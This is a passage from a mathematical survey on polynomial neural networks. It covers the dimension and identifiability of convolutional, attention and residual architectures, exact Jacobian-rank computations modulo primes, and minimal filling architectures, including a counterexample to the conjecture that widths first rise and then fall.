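For one hidden layer, k = 2d_1 and m = 1, so r ≥ 8d_1^2 is enough. The paper gives 7d_1^2, which does not agree with its formula. In deeper networks, earlier layers raise the degree of the polynomials entering each later layer, so the bound grows rapidly. For the architecture (2,3,2,3), the bound requires degree 72 in the first hidden layer and degree 1,594 in the second.

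Chang and Hendi (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree*, removed this growth in October. They proved that r ≥ (5k^2 − 9k + 8)/2 is enough, whatever the degree of the p_i. For a network without biases, with an activation that is zero at zero, this becomes

r ≥ 10D^2 − 9D + 4,

where D is the largest width before the output. For every such r and a generic σ, the weights are identifiable exactly when they are not a subnetwork. For (2,3,2,3) a single activation of degree 67 is enough, or degrees 67 and 26 if the two hidden layers have different activations.

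Chang and Hendi's proof treats a relation λ_1 σ(p_1) + ... + λ_s σ(p_s) = 0 as a curve. As t varies, the point (p_1(t), ..., p_s(t)) moves along the hypersurface λ_1 σ(x_1) + ... + λ_s σ(x_s) = 0. If a generic σ had such relations, one could change σ slightly in any direction and deform the curve to match. But a hypersurface of high degree allows very few such deformations. Chang and Hendi make this precise with the Riemann–Roch theorem, which relates the number of independent ways to deform a curve to its degree. They show that, for r in their range, a quantity that cannot be negative would have to be negative.

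Some explicit activations of lower degree also work. Kohn and colleagues show that σ(z) = (z + 1)^r − 1 has the required property for r ≥ k^2 − 1 when the p_i are zero at the origin. The polynomials 1, 1 + p_1, ..., 1 + p_k all have constant term 1, so no two are proportional, and Newman and Slater's theorem applies to their powers. For (2,3,2,3), k = 6, so the activation (z + 1)^35 − 1 makes weights identifiable whenever they do not define a subnetwork.

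Kohn and colleagues describe a use of such results in model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another. If two networks compute exactly the same function and neither is a subnetwork, their hidden layers differ only in the order of the neurons, so a permutation is enough to connect them. Separately trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function, and the theorem does not cover functions that are merely close.

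### Cases without a proof

For pure powers, proofs are missing mainly for networks whose layers widen while r is small. The condition on pairs is sufficient but not necessary, and there is no general formula for the dimension in the cases between it and the simple coefficient counts. Global identifiability is also open for many networks that satisfy only the condition on pairs, and for most deep networks with a single output when r lies between the linear and quadratic bounds.

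The original conjecture of Kohn and colleagues for generic activations remains open in its strong form, where a single set of good activations of each degree works for polynomials p_i of every degree. In the theorem of Chang and Hendi, the set of good activations may shrink as the degree of the p_i grows. A fixed architecture produces polynomials of bounded degree, so its identifiability does not depend on the strong form.

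Biases leave a more serious gap, because the peeling argument then also needs the constant 1 to be linearly independent of σ(p_1), ..., σ(p_k), and neither paper proves this for generic activations. All these bounds are also far above the degrees that people use. For a network with 100 neurons in its widest layer, the bound of Chang and Hendi is 99,104.

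## Proofs for convolutional, attention and residual networks

The theorems on deep polynomial networks assume that every weight can vary independently, but a convolutional layer reuses the same few weights at many positions. A convolutional network is equivalent to a fully connected network in which many weights are equal or zero, but such weights form a set of measure zero, so theorems about generic weights don't apply to them. The theorems also don't cover attention layers, which multiply their inputs with one another, or residual layers, which add their input to their output. Each of these designs has its own symmetries and needs its own dimension count.

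### Linear convolutional networks

A convolutional layer has a filter, a short list of k weights. The layer multiplies the first k inputs by these weights and adds up the results, then moves along by s places (the stride) and repeats this. A linear convolutional network consists of several such layers with no activation between them, so its function is also a convolution, with a single, longer filter. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2021) showed that composing the layers amounts to multiplying polynomials.

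Take a first layer with filter (w_0, w_1, w_2) and stride 2, followed by a layer with filter (v_0, v_1). On five inputs, the first layer gives two numbers and the second combines them into one. Write the first filter as a polynomial in two auxiliary variables y and z. Because of the stride, the second filter uses only their squares:

(v_0 y^2 + v_1 z^2)(w_0 y^2 + w_1 yz + w_2 z^2) = Ay^4 + By^3 z + Cy^2 z^2 + Dyz^3 + Ez^4.

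The coefficients A, ..., E are the five entries of the combined filter. For example, C = v_0 w_2 + v_1 w_0, because both positions of the first filter cover the middle input.

There are five weights and one rescaling, since multiplying one filter by λ and the other by 1/λ changes nothing. A polynomial has only finitely many factors up to scale, so no other continuous symmetry exists and the dimension is 4. The function space is therefore a hypersurface in a five-dimensional space. Kohn, Montúfar and colleagues (2023), in *Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks*, describe it by

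AD^2 + B^2 E − BCD = 0 and C^2 − 4AE ≥ 0.

The equation means that By^2 + Dz^2 divides the even-power part of the polynomial. If B or D is non-zero, this gives a real factorisation. The inequality matters only when B = D = 0. For example, it rules out y^4 + z^4, so no weights give the combined filter (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), although this filter lies in the neurovariety.

For filter sizes k_1, ..., k_L, the same count gives dimension k_1 + ... + k_L − (L − 1), whatever the strides. The strides affect only the length of the combined filter. If every stride before the last layer is 1, this length equals the dimension and the architecture is filling. Larger strides in those layers make the combined filter longer than the dimension.

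Two filters of size 2 with stride 1 form a filling architecture, but the product of their polynomials is always a quadratic with real linear factors, so it is never y^2 + z^2. Filters of sizes 3 and 2 give every cubic, because every real cubic has a real linear factor. Kohn and colleagues prove that a network with stride 1 represents every combined filter exactly when at most one of its filter sizes is even.

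Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between adjacent layers of a fully connected linear network leaves the network's function unchanged. In a linear convolutional network, this would generally break the pattern of repeated weights, so only scalar rescalings remain possible.

### Powers between the convolutions

With the activation x^r for r ≥ 2, one rescaling remains between successive layers, but scaling the first filter by λ now requires scaling the second by λ^(−r) instead of λ^(−1). The neurons in a layer share a filter, so they must rescale together instead of one by one. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) prove in *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks* that the dimension is again k_1 + ... + k_L − L + 1.

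The smallest example is a weight-sharing version of (3,2,1), which is defective for r = 2. Its first filter is (a, b) and its second is (c, e), both with stride 1, and it computes

c(ax_1 + bx_2)^2 + e(ax_2 + bx_3)^2.

The coefficients of x_1^2, x_1 x_2, x_2^2, x_2 x_3 and x_3^2 are ca^2, 2cab, cb^2 + ea^2, 2eab and eb^2. The ratio of the first two gives b/a, and once we fix the scale of (a, b), the first and last give c and e. The four weights therefore have three degrees of freedom. The rotation of the two hidden neurons that made (3,2,1) defective does not work here, because the rotated neurons would not share a filter.

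By the general theorem, a generic function comes from exactly one weight setting, up to rescaling the filters. Exceptions occur when filters have zeros at one end, because the filters can then shift in opposite directions without changing the function. In the example, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) give x_2^2 in either order. Shahverdi and colleagues show that such cases arise only when a smaller architecture can compute the function, and that even then the function has only finitely many weight settings up to rescaling.

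The proof uses the Segre–Veronese variety, which combines the two varieties from the sections on Boltzmann machines and shallow networks. In the example, the coordinates of its points are the six products of c and e with a^2, ab and b^2. A linear map takes these products to the five coefficients, and its only non-trivial step is adding cb^2 and ea^2.

This description also gives the degree of the neurovariety, which is the number of points where it meets a generic linear space of complementary dimension, counted over the complex numbers. The degree is

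(k_1 + ... + k_L − L)! × the product over i of r^((L−i)(k_i−1)) / (k_i − 1)!

For the example, the degree is 2! × 2 = 4. With filters of size 3 and r = 2, networks with two, three and four layers have dimensions 5, 7 and 9 and degrees 24, 5,760 and 10,321,920.

Shahverdi and colleagues suggest that this combination explains why depth helps, since the number of degrees of freedom stays small while the function space bends through more of the ambient space. This is a heuristic, because a nine-dimensional set has zero volume in a higher-dimensional space however much it bends, and we can't tell from the degree alone how close the set comes to a given function.

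*Learning on a Razor's Edge* considers convolutional networks whose activation is a generic polynomial of high enough degree, which allows no rescalings. It proves that the function computed by a generic network of this kind determines its weights, so the dimension equals the number of weights, k_1 + ... + k_L.

All these theorems assume a single filter per layer. Practical convolutional networks have many filters in each layer, and the next layer mixes their outputs. Reordering the filters leaves the function unchanged, so the function does not determine them uniquely. The single-filter count also does not determine the dimension of these networks.

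### Convolution over a finite group

An ordinary filter stops at the ends of the input. If the inputs sit on a circle instead, the filter can wrap around, and rotating the input then rotates the output. Group convolution extends this from rotations of a circle to any finite group G, a set of n transformations that one can compose and undo. The input has one number x(g) for each element g of G, the filter has one weight θ(h) for each element h, and the layer computes

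(x * θ)(g) = the sum over h of x(gh^(−1)) θ(h).

With L layers there are nL weights. Hendi, Persson and Larfors (2026), in *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove that for every r ≥ 2 the dimension is

L(n − 1) + 1,

which is the number of weights minus the L − 1 rescalings. It depends on the size of the group but not on its structure. The six rotations of a hexagon and the six permutations of three objects both give dimension 11 with two layers, although the order of composition matters only in the second group.

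When r = 1, however, the composition of the layers is convolution with a single filter of n weights, so the dimension is n at every depth. We can move any invertible filter from one linear layer to the next without changing the composition. With a power activation between the layers, we can do this only with filters that have a single non-zero weight, which relabel the neurons by a group element and rescale them.

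The proof starts with the n polynomials that enter the last hidden layer. If another weight setting gives the same function, the r-th power of each of its polynomials must be a linear combination of the original r-th powers. Hendi and colleagues show that, for generic filters, the only r-th powers among these combinations are multiples of the n original ones. The two sets of polynomials therefore agree up to scale and a group shift, and the same argument is then applied to the layer below. Up to rescaling, a generic function thus has n^(L−1) weight settings, one for each choice of shifts between the layers.

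Squares are enough at any depth because the group symmetry relates the hidden neurons to one another. In a general network, the same peeling argument needs a degree that grows with the width.

### Attention without the softmax

Attention layers are the main component of transformers, the networks behind current language models. A layer takes as input a sequence of t vectors x_1, ..., x_t, called tokens, with d entries each. Its weights form an a × d query matrix Q, an a × d key matrix K and a d' × d value matrix V. The score (Kx_j) · (Qx_i) determines how strongly output i uses token j. In standard attention, the softmax function turns the scores for each output into positive numbers that sum to 1.

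"Lightning" self-attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores:

output i = the sum over j of (x_j^T A x_i) V x_j, where A = K^T Q.

Each term contains three input factors, two from x_j and one from x_i, so every output is a homogeneous cubic polynomial in the inputs. Its coefficients are polynomials in the weights, so the methods for polynomial networks apply even though there is no activation function.

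The layer has 2ad + dd' weights. Suppose that a ≤ d. Replacing K by CK and Q by (C^T)^(−1) Q, for any invertible a by a matrix C, leaves A unchanged, which removes a^2 degrees of freedom. Multiplying A by λ and V by 1/λ leaves the output unchanged, which removes one more. If there are no other continuous symmetries,

dim V = 2ad + dd' − a^2 − 1,

where V on the left is the neurovariety. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, prove this formula for t ≥ 2 and d ≥ 2, provided that a or d' is also at least 2. For a > d, the matrix A can be any d by d matrix, and the dimension is d^2 + dd' − 1.

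Their proof relies on the fact that a polynomial factors in only one way up to scale. The terms of output 1 that contain only x_1 are the linear forms in Vx_1 times the quadratic form x_1^T A x_1, so they generically determine V and the symmetric part of A. The terms that mix x_1 with x_2 determine the rest of A.

The redundancy depends strongly on a. With d = d' = a = 512, the layer has 786,432 weights and dimension 524,287, so a third of the weights are redundant. With a = 64, it has 327,680 weights and dimension 323,583, so just over 1% are redundant.

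### A case with ten weights

Let d = a = 2, d' = 1 and t = 2. Q and K together have 8 weights and V has 2, so the formula gives 10 − 4 − 1 = 5.

To check this by hand, call the two tokens x and y. Let V = (p, q) and let A have rows (α, β) and (γ, δ). The part of the output for x that involves both tokens is

(p y_1 + q y_2)(α y_1 + γ y_2) x_1 + (p y_1 + q y_2)(β y_1 + δ y_2) x_2.

Setting y equal to x gives the part that involves x alone, and swapping x and y gives the other output. The six coefficients of the two quadratics in y that multiply x_1 and x_2 therefore determine all the coefficients.

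These quadratics share the linear factor p y_1 + q y_2. If they are A_1 y_1^2 + B_1 y_1 y_2 + C_1 y_2^2 and A_2 y_1^2 + B_2 y_1 y_2 + C_2 y_2^2, a common factor requires

(A_1 C_2 − A_2 C_1)^2 = (A_1 B_2 − A_2 B_1)(B_1 C_2 − B_2 C_1).

One equation on six numbers leaves a set of dimension 5, as the formula predicts. For instance, p = 1, q = 2, α = 1, β = 3, γ = 0 and δ = 1 give y_1^2 + 2y_1 y_2 and 3y_1^2 + 7y_1 y_2 + 2y_2^2, and both sides of the equation equal 4. For the pair y_1^2 and y_2^2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so no choice of the ten weights produces this pair.

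The ambient space of all pairs of cubics in four variables has 40 dimensions. In this case, half of the coefficients are always zero, linear relations reduce the remaining 20 to six dimensions, and the equation above removes one more.

### Equations for larger attention layers

*Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) extends this description to all sizes. For one output coordinate, the terms that mix two tokens give d quadratics, one for each entry of x_i. An attention layer can produce these quadratics, at least over the complex numbers, exactly when they share a linear factor and their remaining factors span a space of dimension at most a. The terms with a single token form a cubic that is the product of a linear form and a quadratic form of rank at most 2a.

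These conditions lead to several families of equations. Some require certain matrices of coefficients to have low rank, and others, like the one above, require two quadratics to have a common factor. In small cases where a computer could find all the generators, Alexandr and colleagues found that their constructions accounted for every one. For a = 1, they prove that two of the families are enough to define the variety of mixed terms.

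If the coefficients of a target function violate one of these equations, no weights compute the function, and evaluating that equation once is enough to prove it. A target that satisfies all the equations may still lie outside the real function space.

The monomials that can occur in a layer's output also limit what it can compute. A lightning layer never multiplies entries of three different tokens, so for long sequences only a fraction of about 3(d + 1)/(dt) of all cubic monomials occur anywhere in its output. At d = 512 and t = 1,000, this is about 0.3%.

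### Deep attention

Stacking lightning layers introduces a third symmetry. Let C be an invertible matrix acting on the vectors passed from one layer to the next. If the first layer's V becomes CV, replacing the next layer's V with VC^(−1) and its A with (C^T)^(−1) A C^(−1) undoes the change. As in a linear network, these changes of basis are possible because an attention layer has no coordinatewise activation.

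Henry and colleagues prove that, for generic weights, nothing else leaves the function unchanged. Their dimension formula assumes at least three tokens, a ≥ 2 in every layer, and hidden vectors of one common length d ≥ 2 that is no longer than the input or output vectors. If all vectors have length d and every layer has the same a ≤ d, then

dim V = d^2 + L(2ad − a^2 − 1).

For L = 2 and d = a = 3, there are 54 weights. The symmetry between queries and keys removes 9 dimensions in each layer, the change of basis between the layers removes 9, and the two scalings remove 2. This leaves 25 dimensions, which agrees with the formula: 9 + 2 × 8 = 25.

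Once the scores are written in terms of the original inputs, the function depends on the value matrices only through their product, so together they contribute d^2 dimensions. For d = 512 and a = 64, each additional layer has 327,680 weights but adds only 61,439 dimensions. The formula covers attention layers stacked directly on top of one another, but not transformers, which place skip connections and fully connected layers between them.

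Transformers run several attention heads in parallel in each layer and combine their outputs. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) compares each head to a neuron. Heads can be swapped like neurons, but a neuron has one rescaling factor, while a head has an invertible matrix that acts on its whole output. The theorem for deep lightning attention networks covers only one head per layer.

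### Attention with the softmax

None of these polynomial theorems covers softmax attention. Softmax uses exponentials and division, so the outputs are not polynomials, and the function space does not lie in a finite-dimensional space of polynomials. Its dimension can still be defined as the generic rank of the Jacobian.

Normalising the scores breaks the scaling symmetry, because doubling A changes the proportions in which tokens mix. For a single softmax layer with non-zero V, Henry and colleagues proved that the function determines A and V uniquely. They conjectured that in deep networks, too, normalising removes only the scaling symmetries, which would make the dimension larger by L than in the lightning case. They tested this on two-layer networks with vector lengths from 3 to 10 by computing the Jacobian rank at random weights on 250 random inputs. The rank matched the prediction every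 time.

In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) proved the conjecture for softmax and all other positive, injective, real-analytic functions of the scores. The theorem covers networks with one head per layer, no mask and no skip connections. The proof is analytic and uses tokens that differ from a common vector by deviations of size ε. A layer that receives such tokens shifts their average by an amount of order ε^2 and shrinks the deviations to order ε^3. The second layer therefore shifts the average by order ε^6 and the third by order ε^18. Because these orders differ, one can recover the score matrices one at a time, starting with the first layer's.

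The same expansion shows that this kind of identifiability can be weak in practice. With ε = 0.1, the first contribution of the fourth layer is of order 10^(−54), far below the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Two different fourth layers compute different functions, but measurements near equal tokens would never distinguish them.

### Skip connections

A residual network adds the input of each layer to its output. In the version that Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks Are Generically Identifiable*, study, every layer has the same width d, and

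f_l(x) = σ(W_l f_(l−1)(x) + b_l) + f_(l−1)(x), starting from f_0(x) = x.

The term f_(l−1) is the skip connection, and b_l is a bias vector. These networks also apply the activation after the last weight matrix, unlike those in the earlier sections.

The skip connection removes the rescaling and permutation symmetries of plain power networks. Rescaling the weights that enter a neuron changes σ(W_l f_(l−1)) but not the added term f_(l−1), so rescaling the next layer's weights cannot undo the change. Permuting the neurons cannot be undone in the next layer either, because each neuron's output is added to a particular coordinate of f_(l−1).

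Dahlgren and colleagues prove that, without biases and with σ(z) = z^r for any r ≥ 2, a generic function determines all the weights, except that each row of each weight matrix can change sign when r is even. With biases, the same holds for r ≥ 3, and each bias changes sign with its row. If σ is a generic polynomial of degree 5 or more, the weights are unique, with or without biases. In all these cases the dimension equals the number of parameters, Ld^2 without biases and L(d^2 + d) with them. Three layers of width 3 without biases have dimension 27, while the plain architecture (3,3,3,3) has dimension 21.

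A network of width 1 with two layers and squares shows the effect:

f_2(x) = x + (a^2 + b^2) x^2 + 2a^2 b^2 x^3 + a^4 b^2 x^4,

where a and b are the two weights. If both are non-zero, twice the last coefficient divided by the one before it gives a^2, and the coefficient of x^2 then gives b^2. Without the skip connections the network would compute only a^4 b^2 x^4, which has one degree of freedom.

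No output in these networks mixes the powers of several neurons, so the proofs need neither the linear independence of large powers nor a degree bound that grows with the width. Each output coordinate has the form p^r + u, where p is the polynomial that one neuron receives and u is the term from the skip connection. Let p have degree R; the degree of u is at most R. If another weight setting gives the same output as q^r + v, then p^r − q^r = v − u has degree at most R. But in a network without biases, p^r − q^r has degree at least (r − 1)R + 1 unless q equals p up to sign. This exceeds R, so p and q agree up to sign and u equals v. The argument then continues with the layer below.

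The result therefore depends on the form of the layer. Many practical residual blocks have a second weight matrix and compute f + W'σ(Wf). The neurons inside such a block can still be permuted, and with a power activation also rescaled, without changing the block's output, because adjusting W' can undo both changes.

Researchers have suggested that skip connections make networks easier to train because they break symmetries. Dahlgren and colleagues prove that the symmetries disappear for their class of networks, but they do not prove that this is why training improves. The case of networks whose width changes from layer to layer remains open.

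### The counts side by side

In the table, n is the number of elements of the group, and the attention rows assume a ≤ d. "Weights" excludes biases.

| Architecture | Weights | Symmetries of a generic function | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, linear or x^r | k_1 + ... + k_L | L − 1 rescalings; in the linear case sometimes finitely many regroupings of factors | k_1 + ... + k_L − L + 1 |
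| Convolution, generic polynomial of high degree | k_1 + ... + k_L | none | k_1 + ... + k_L |
| Group convolution, x^r with r ≥ 2 | nL | L − 1 rescalings and finitely many group shifts | L(n − 1) + 1 |
| Lightning attention, one layer | 2ad + dd' | invertible a by a matrices and one scaling | 2ad + dd' − a^2 − 1 |
| Lightning attention, L layers, all vectors of length d | L(2ad + d^2) | as above in each layer, plus invertible d by d matrices between layers | d^2 + L(2ad − a^2 − 1) |
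| Residual, x^r with r ≥ 2 | Ld^2 | sign changes if r is even, otherwise none | Ld^2 |
| Residual, generic polynomial of degree 5 or more | Ld^2 | none | Ld^2 |

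## Computer calculations: Jacobian ranks and the widths that fill the space

No general theorem gives the dimension of the neurovariety for deep networks that widen while the activation degree is small, but a computer can often find it for a single architecture. At almost every weight setting, the rank of the Jacobian equals this dimension, so computing the rank at one typical setting is enough. Kileel and colleagues wrote a program for this in 2019 and used it to look for the smallest networks that fill their ambient space.

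### From random weights to a rank

The program picks the weights at random and then works through the network twice. The forward pass computes each neuron's output polynomial, and the backward pass computes the derivative of each network output with respect to each neuron's input. To get the derivative of a network output with respect to one weight, the program multiplies the polynomial from the neuron where the weight starts by the derivative for the neuron where it ends. This is backpropagation, the method engineers use to train networks, with polynomials in place of numbers. The coefficients of each product form one column of the Jacobian, and row reduction gives the rank.

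The architecture (2,1,1) with r = 2 computes w(ax_1 + bx_2)^2. At a = 1, b = 0 and w = 1, the derivatives with respect to a, b and w are 2x_1^2, 2x_1 x_2 and x_1^2. In the basis x_1^2, x_1 x_2, x_2^2, the Jacobian's columns are (2,0,0), (0,2,0) and (1,0,0), so its rank is 2, which is the dimension of this network's neurovariety.

The arithmetic has to be exact, since rounding errors can make dependent columns look independent. But exact whole numbers grow quickly. If the activation function squares its input and the network has seven layers of weights, the first layer's weights appear to the 64th power. Calculating modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p, keeps the numbers small. One version of the program by Kileel and colleagues also replaces the inputs with random numbers modulo p. Each input gives a linear equation for the unknown coefficients, and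 enough inputs determine them all. Solving these equations is usually faster than multiplying out polynomials. Kubjas and colleagues later published a corrected version of the code, and Massarenti and Mella provide a library for the algebra system Magma.

### What a rank modulo a prime proves

If the Jacobian has rank k modulo p, then some k by k submatrix has a determinant that is not divisible by p. That determinant is therefore not zero, so the Jacobian also has rank at least k in ordinary arithmetic, and the dimension is at least k. One such calculation proves the bound, and anyone can check it with the same weights and prime.

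A low rank proves much less, because the weights may lie in the exceptional set where the rank drops, or the prime may be a bad one. For (2,1,1) with r = 2, the prime 2 is bad. The derivatives with respect to a and b are always multiples of 2, so the rank modulo 2 never exceeds 1. For any architecture, only finitely many primes are bad.

*Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks* (Dao and Rodriguez, 2026) uses the primes 100,003 and 100,153, draws two random weight settings for each and keeps the highest rank. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a non-zero polynomial of degree D modulo p vanishes at a random point with probability at most D/p. In a network with squared activations, seven layers of weights and 65 output coefficients, the determinants that decide whether the rank is 65 have degree at most 65 × 126 = 8,190 in the weights. If the true rank is 65 and stays 65 modulo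 the prime, a single draw misses it with probability at most 8.2%, and two draws both miss it with probability at most 0.7%. A low computed rank is therefore strong evidence that the dimension is low, but proving it requires a separate argument.

### Upper bounds from splitting the network

Kileel and colleagues supplied a tool for such proofs. For any hidden layer k,

dim(d_0, ..., d_L) ≤ dim(d_0, ..., d_k) + dim(d_k, ..., d_L) − d_k,

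where dim stands for the dimension of the neurovariety. The layers up to k compute d_k polynomials, and the remaining layers compute a function of their r-th powers. The two functions together determine the function of the whole network, so its dimension is at most the sum of theirs. Rescaling each of the d_k polynomials and undoing the change in the upper part leaves the result the same, which removes d_k dimensions. The coefficient counts for (2,3,2,3) in the section on deep networks are applications of this bound.

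The bound is often lower than the expected dimension. The architecture (3,2,3,1) with r = 2 has 15 weights and 5 hidden neurons, so its expected dimension is 10. Splitting it at the first hidden layer gives 6 + 3 − 2 = 7, where the 3 comes from (2,3,1), which produces a single quadratic in two variables and so has three coefficients. For networks with one output, Massarenti and Mella include the split at the second-to-last hidden layer in their definition of the expected dimension. By their definition, (3,2,3,1) is therefore not defective, although its dimension is three less than the expected dimension used in this report.

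When an upper bound equals a computed rank, the dimension is known exactly. For (5,4,3,1) with r = 2, the formula predicts 35 − 7 = 28. Dao and Rodriguez split the network after its first layer. The first part, (5,4), has dimension 20, and the Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem gives dimension 9 for (4,3,1), so the upper bound is 20 + 9 − 4 = 25. The computed rank is also 25, so the dimension is 25 and the defect is 3.

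### Minimal filling architectures

A single Jacobian whose rank equals the number of coefficients is enough to prove that an architecture is filling. A filling architecture is minimal if narrowing any hidden layer would stop it from filling. Narrowing a hidden layer cannot enlarge the function space, because the wider network can represent the same functions with some weights set to zero. To check that a filling architecture is minimal, it is therefore enough to test the networks with one hidden width reduced by one.

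Kileel and colleagues searched for minimal filling architectures with two inputs, one output and r = 2.

| L | Degree | Coefficients | Minimal filling architectures listed in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | (2,2,2,1) |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | (2,3,3,2,1) |
| 5 | 16 | 17 | (2,3,3,3,2,1) |
| 6 | 32 | 33 | (2,3,3,4,4,2,1) |
| 7 | 64 | 65 | (2,3,4,5,6,4,2,1) |
| 8 | 128 | 129 | (2,3,4,5,7,7,6,2,1), (2,3,5,5,7,7,5,2,1) |
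| 9 | 256 | 257 | (2,3,4,8,8,8,8,8,4,1), (2,3,4,5,8,9,8,8,4,1) |

The full ranks prove that these networks fill the space. Smaller networks had low ranks at random weights, which suggested that the listed networks are minimal, and Dao and Rodriguez later proved this for the rows up to L = 7. They also proved that each entry up to L = 6 is the only minimal one at its depth.

Kileel and colleagues also proved that certain widths are always sufficient. An architecture is filling if, for every i from 1 to L − 1,

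d_(L−i) ≥ min{ d_L × r^(i d_0), binom(r^(L−i) + d_0 − 1, r^(L−i)) }.

The first number in the minimum comes from a theorem of Fröberg, Ottaviani and Shapiro. Over the complex numbers, a generic homogeneous polynomial of degree rs in d_0 variables is a sum of at most r^(d_0) r-th powers of polynomials of degree s. We can therefore work backwards from the output, giving each layer at most r^(d_0) times as many neurons as the layer after it. The second number is the number of monomials that a layer's activated polynomials can contain, and that many neurons are enough to produce all of them. For the setting in the table with L = 7, the minimum gives the widths (2,3,5,9,17,16,4,1), which are much larger than necessary.

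Dao and Rodriguez proved that hidden layer i of a minimal filling architecture never has more than binom(r^i + d_0 − 1, r^i) neurons, since the polynomials from any further neurons would be linear combinations of the others. The search for minimal architectures is therefore finite, but it grows quickly. At L = 7, with two inputs and a squaring activation, the caps are 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and 65, which leaves 4,922,775 lists of hidden widths. Their search program drops every candidate wider than one that fills and every candidate narrower than one that seems not to fill. Massarenti and Mella used Dao and Rodriguez's techniques to find one of their own examples.

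### Layers that are too narrow

A single narrow layer can stop a network from filling the space, however wide the other layers are. Kileel and colleagues proved a bottleneck theorem: if r ≥ 2, d_0 ≥ 2 and the hidden layer at a fixed position i has at most 2d_0 − 2 neurons, then beyond some depth no choice of the other widths makes the network fill the space.

For two inputs, the critical width is 2, and the recursive bound is enough to prove the theorem. Take a first hidden layer of width 2, one output and r = 2. The first part, (2,2), has dimension 4. The rest produces one polynomial of degree 2^(L−2) in two variables. The bound is

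4 + (2^(L−2) + 1) − 2 = 2^(L−2) + 3,

while filling requires 2^(L−1) + 1. The two numbers are equal at L = 3, and from L = 4 on the bound is too small. This is exactly where the first hidden width in the table changes from 2 to 3. Layers of width 2 still appear near the output, because the theorem fixes a layer's position counted from the input and then lets the depth grow.

With more inputs, the proof needs geometry. Once the weights up to layer i are fixed, the output depends on the input only through the d_i polynomials that layer i computes. If these polynomials take the same values at two inputs, real or complex, then every function the later layers compute must also agree at those inputs. Equality of the polynomials imposes d_i equations on the pair's 2d_0 coordinates, so if d_i = 2d_0 − 2, a two-parameter family of such pairs generally remains. One parameter only rescales both inputs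 together, which leaves a curve of constraints on the output. The number of independent constraints grows with the degree of the output, but the d_i polynomials have a fixed number of coefficients, so at some depth the constraints outnumber the coefficients and the network can't fill the space.

With three inputs, for example, a hidden layer of four neurons eventually prevents the network from filling the space. Kileel and colleagues also showed that a layer of 2d_0 neurons does not create a bottleneck if an open conjecture in algebra is true. Their theorem does not settle the width 2d_0 − 1.

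### The conjecture that widths rise and then fall

In every row of the 2019 table, the widths increase up to some layer and then decrease, if we allow equal neighbours. Kileel and colleagues conjectured that this holds for every minimal filling architecture. It also fits a common rule of thumb, by which a network first expands to build up features and then contracts towards the output. Dao and Rodriguez refuted the conjecture with the architecture

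(2,3,4,5,4,6,4,1), with r = 2,

whose widths fall from 5 to 4 and then rise to 6. It has 110 weights and 26 hidden neurons, so there are 84 effective weights to fill 65 dimensions. Dao and Rodriguez print a complete set of weights for which the Jacobian has rank 65 modulo 101, which proves that the network fills.

To prove that it is minimal, they narrowed each hidden layer in turn and bounded the dimension from above.

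| Narrowed architecture | Highest rank found | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2,4,5,4,6,4,1) | 35 | 53 |
| (2,3,3,5,4,6,4,1) | 60 | 61 |
| (2,3,4,4,4,6,4,1) | 62 | 63 |
| (2,3,4,5,3,6,4,1) | 39 | 39 |
| (2,3,4,5,4,5,4,1) | 61 | 62 |
| (2,3,4,5,4,6,3,1) | 59 | 62 |

All six upper bounds are below 65, so none of these networks fills. The gaps between ranks and bounds don't matter for the proof.

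The fourth row narrows the layer in the dip from 4 to 3. Split the network there. The first part, (2,3,4,5,3), produces three polynomials of degree 8 in two variables, with 9 coefficients each, so its dimension is at most 27. The second part, (3,6,4,1), produces one polynomial of degree 4 in three variables, which has 15 coefficients. Therefore

dim(2,3,4,5,3,6,4,1) ≤ 27 + 15 − 3 = 39.

This holds however wide the other layers are. With four neurons in the dip, the same split gives 36 + 35 − 4 = 67, which no longer rules out filling the space. The layer can be this narrow because each polynomial that passes through it already has nine coefficients. The next layer needs six neurons. With five, the last part of the network is (5,4,1), which produces a quadratic in five variables with only 15 coefficients. Splitting on both sides of the matrix between the two layers gives 36 + 20 + 15 − 4 −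 5 = 62, which is too small to fill the space.

There are 13 minimal filling architectures for L = 7, although the 2019 table lists only one. Of the 13, only (2,3,4,5,4,6,4,1) has a dip, where the widths fall and then rise again. Dao and Rodriguez proved that these 13 are the only ones. By the recursive bound, every filling architecture of this depth is at least as wide in each layer as (2,3,3,4,4,4,2,1). They removed all architectures that are at least as wide in every layer as one of the 13, which left 15 families, and showed that no architecture in these families has dimension above 64.

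The conjecture does hold for networks with at most three layers of weights. Dao and Rodriguez derive this from three facts about a minimal filling architecture with r ≥ 2:

- The first hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, since otherwise the outputs depend on too few combinations of the inputs.
- The first hidden layer has at most as many neurons as there are monomials of degree r.
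- The last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are outputs, or as there are monomials in one output, whichever number is smaller.

With three layers of weights, a dip would require d_1 > d_2 and d_2 < d_3. The third fact then implies that d_2 is at least the number of monomials of degree r^2. That number is at least the number of monomials of degree r, which is at least d_1. So d_2 ≥ d_1, which contradicts d_1 > d_2.

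Four layers are enough for a counterexample. The architecture (2,6,5,38,1) with r = 6 produces a polynomial of degree 216 with 217 coefficients, and the program computes a rank of 217. Narrowing any one hidden layer by a single neuron brings the dimension below 217. With 5 neurons in the first hidden layer, the network has 263 weights and 48 hidden neurons, so the dimension is at most 263 − 48 = 215. With 4 in the second, the bound is 12 + 24 + 84 − 10 = 110. With 37 in the third, it is 35 + 185 + 37 − 42 = 215, where 35 is the number of coefficients in the five polynomials of degree 6 that enter the second hidden layer.

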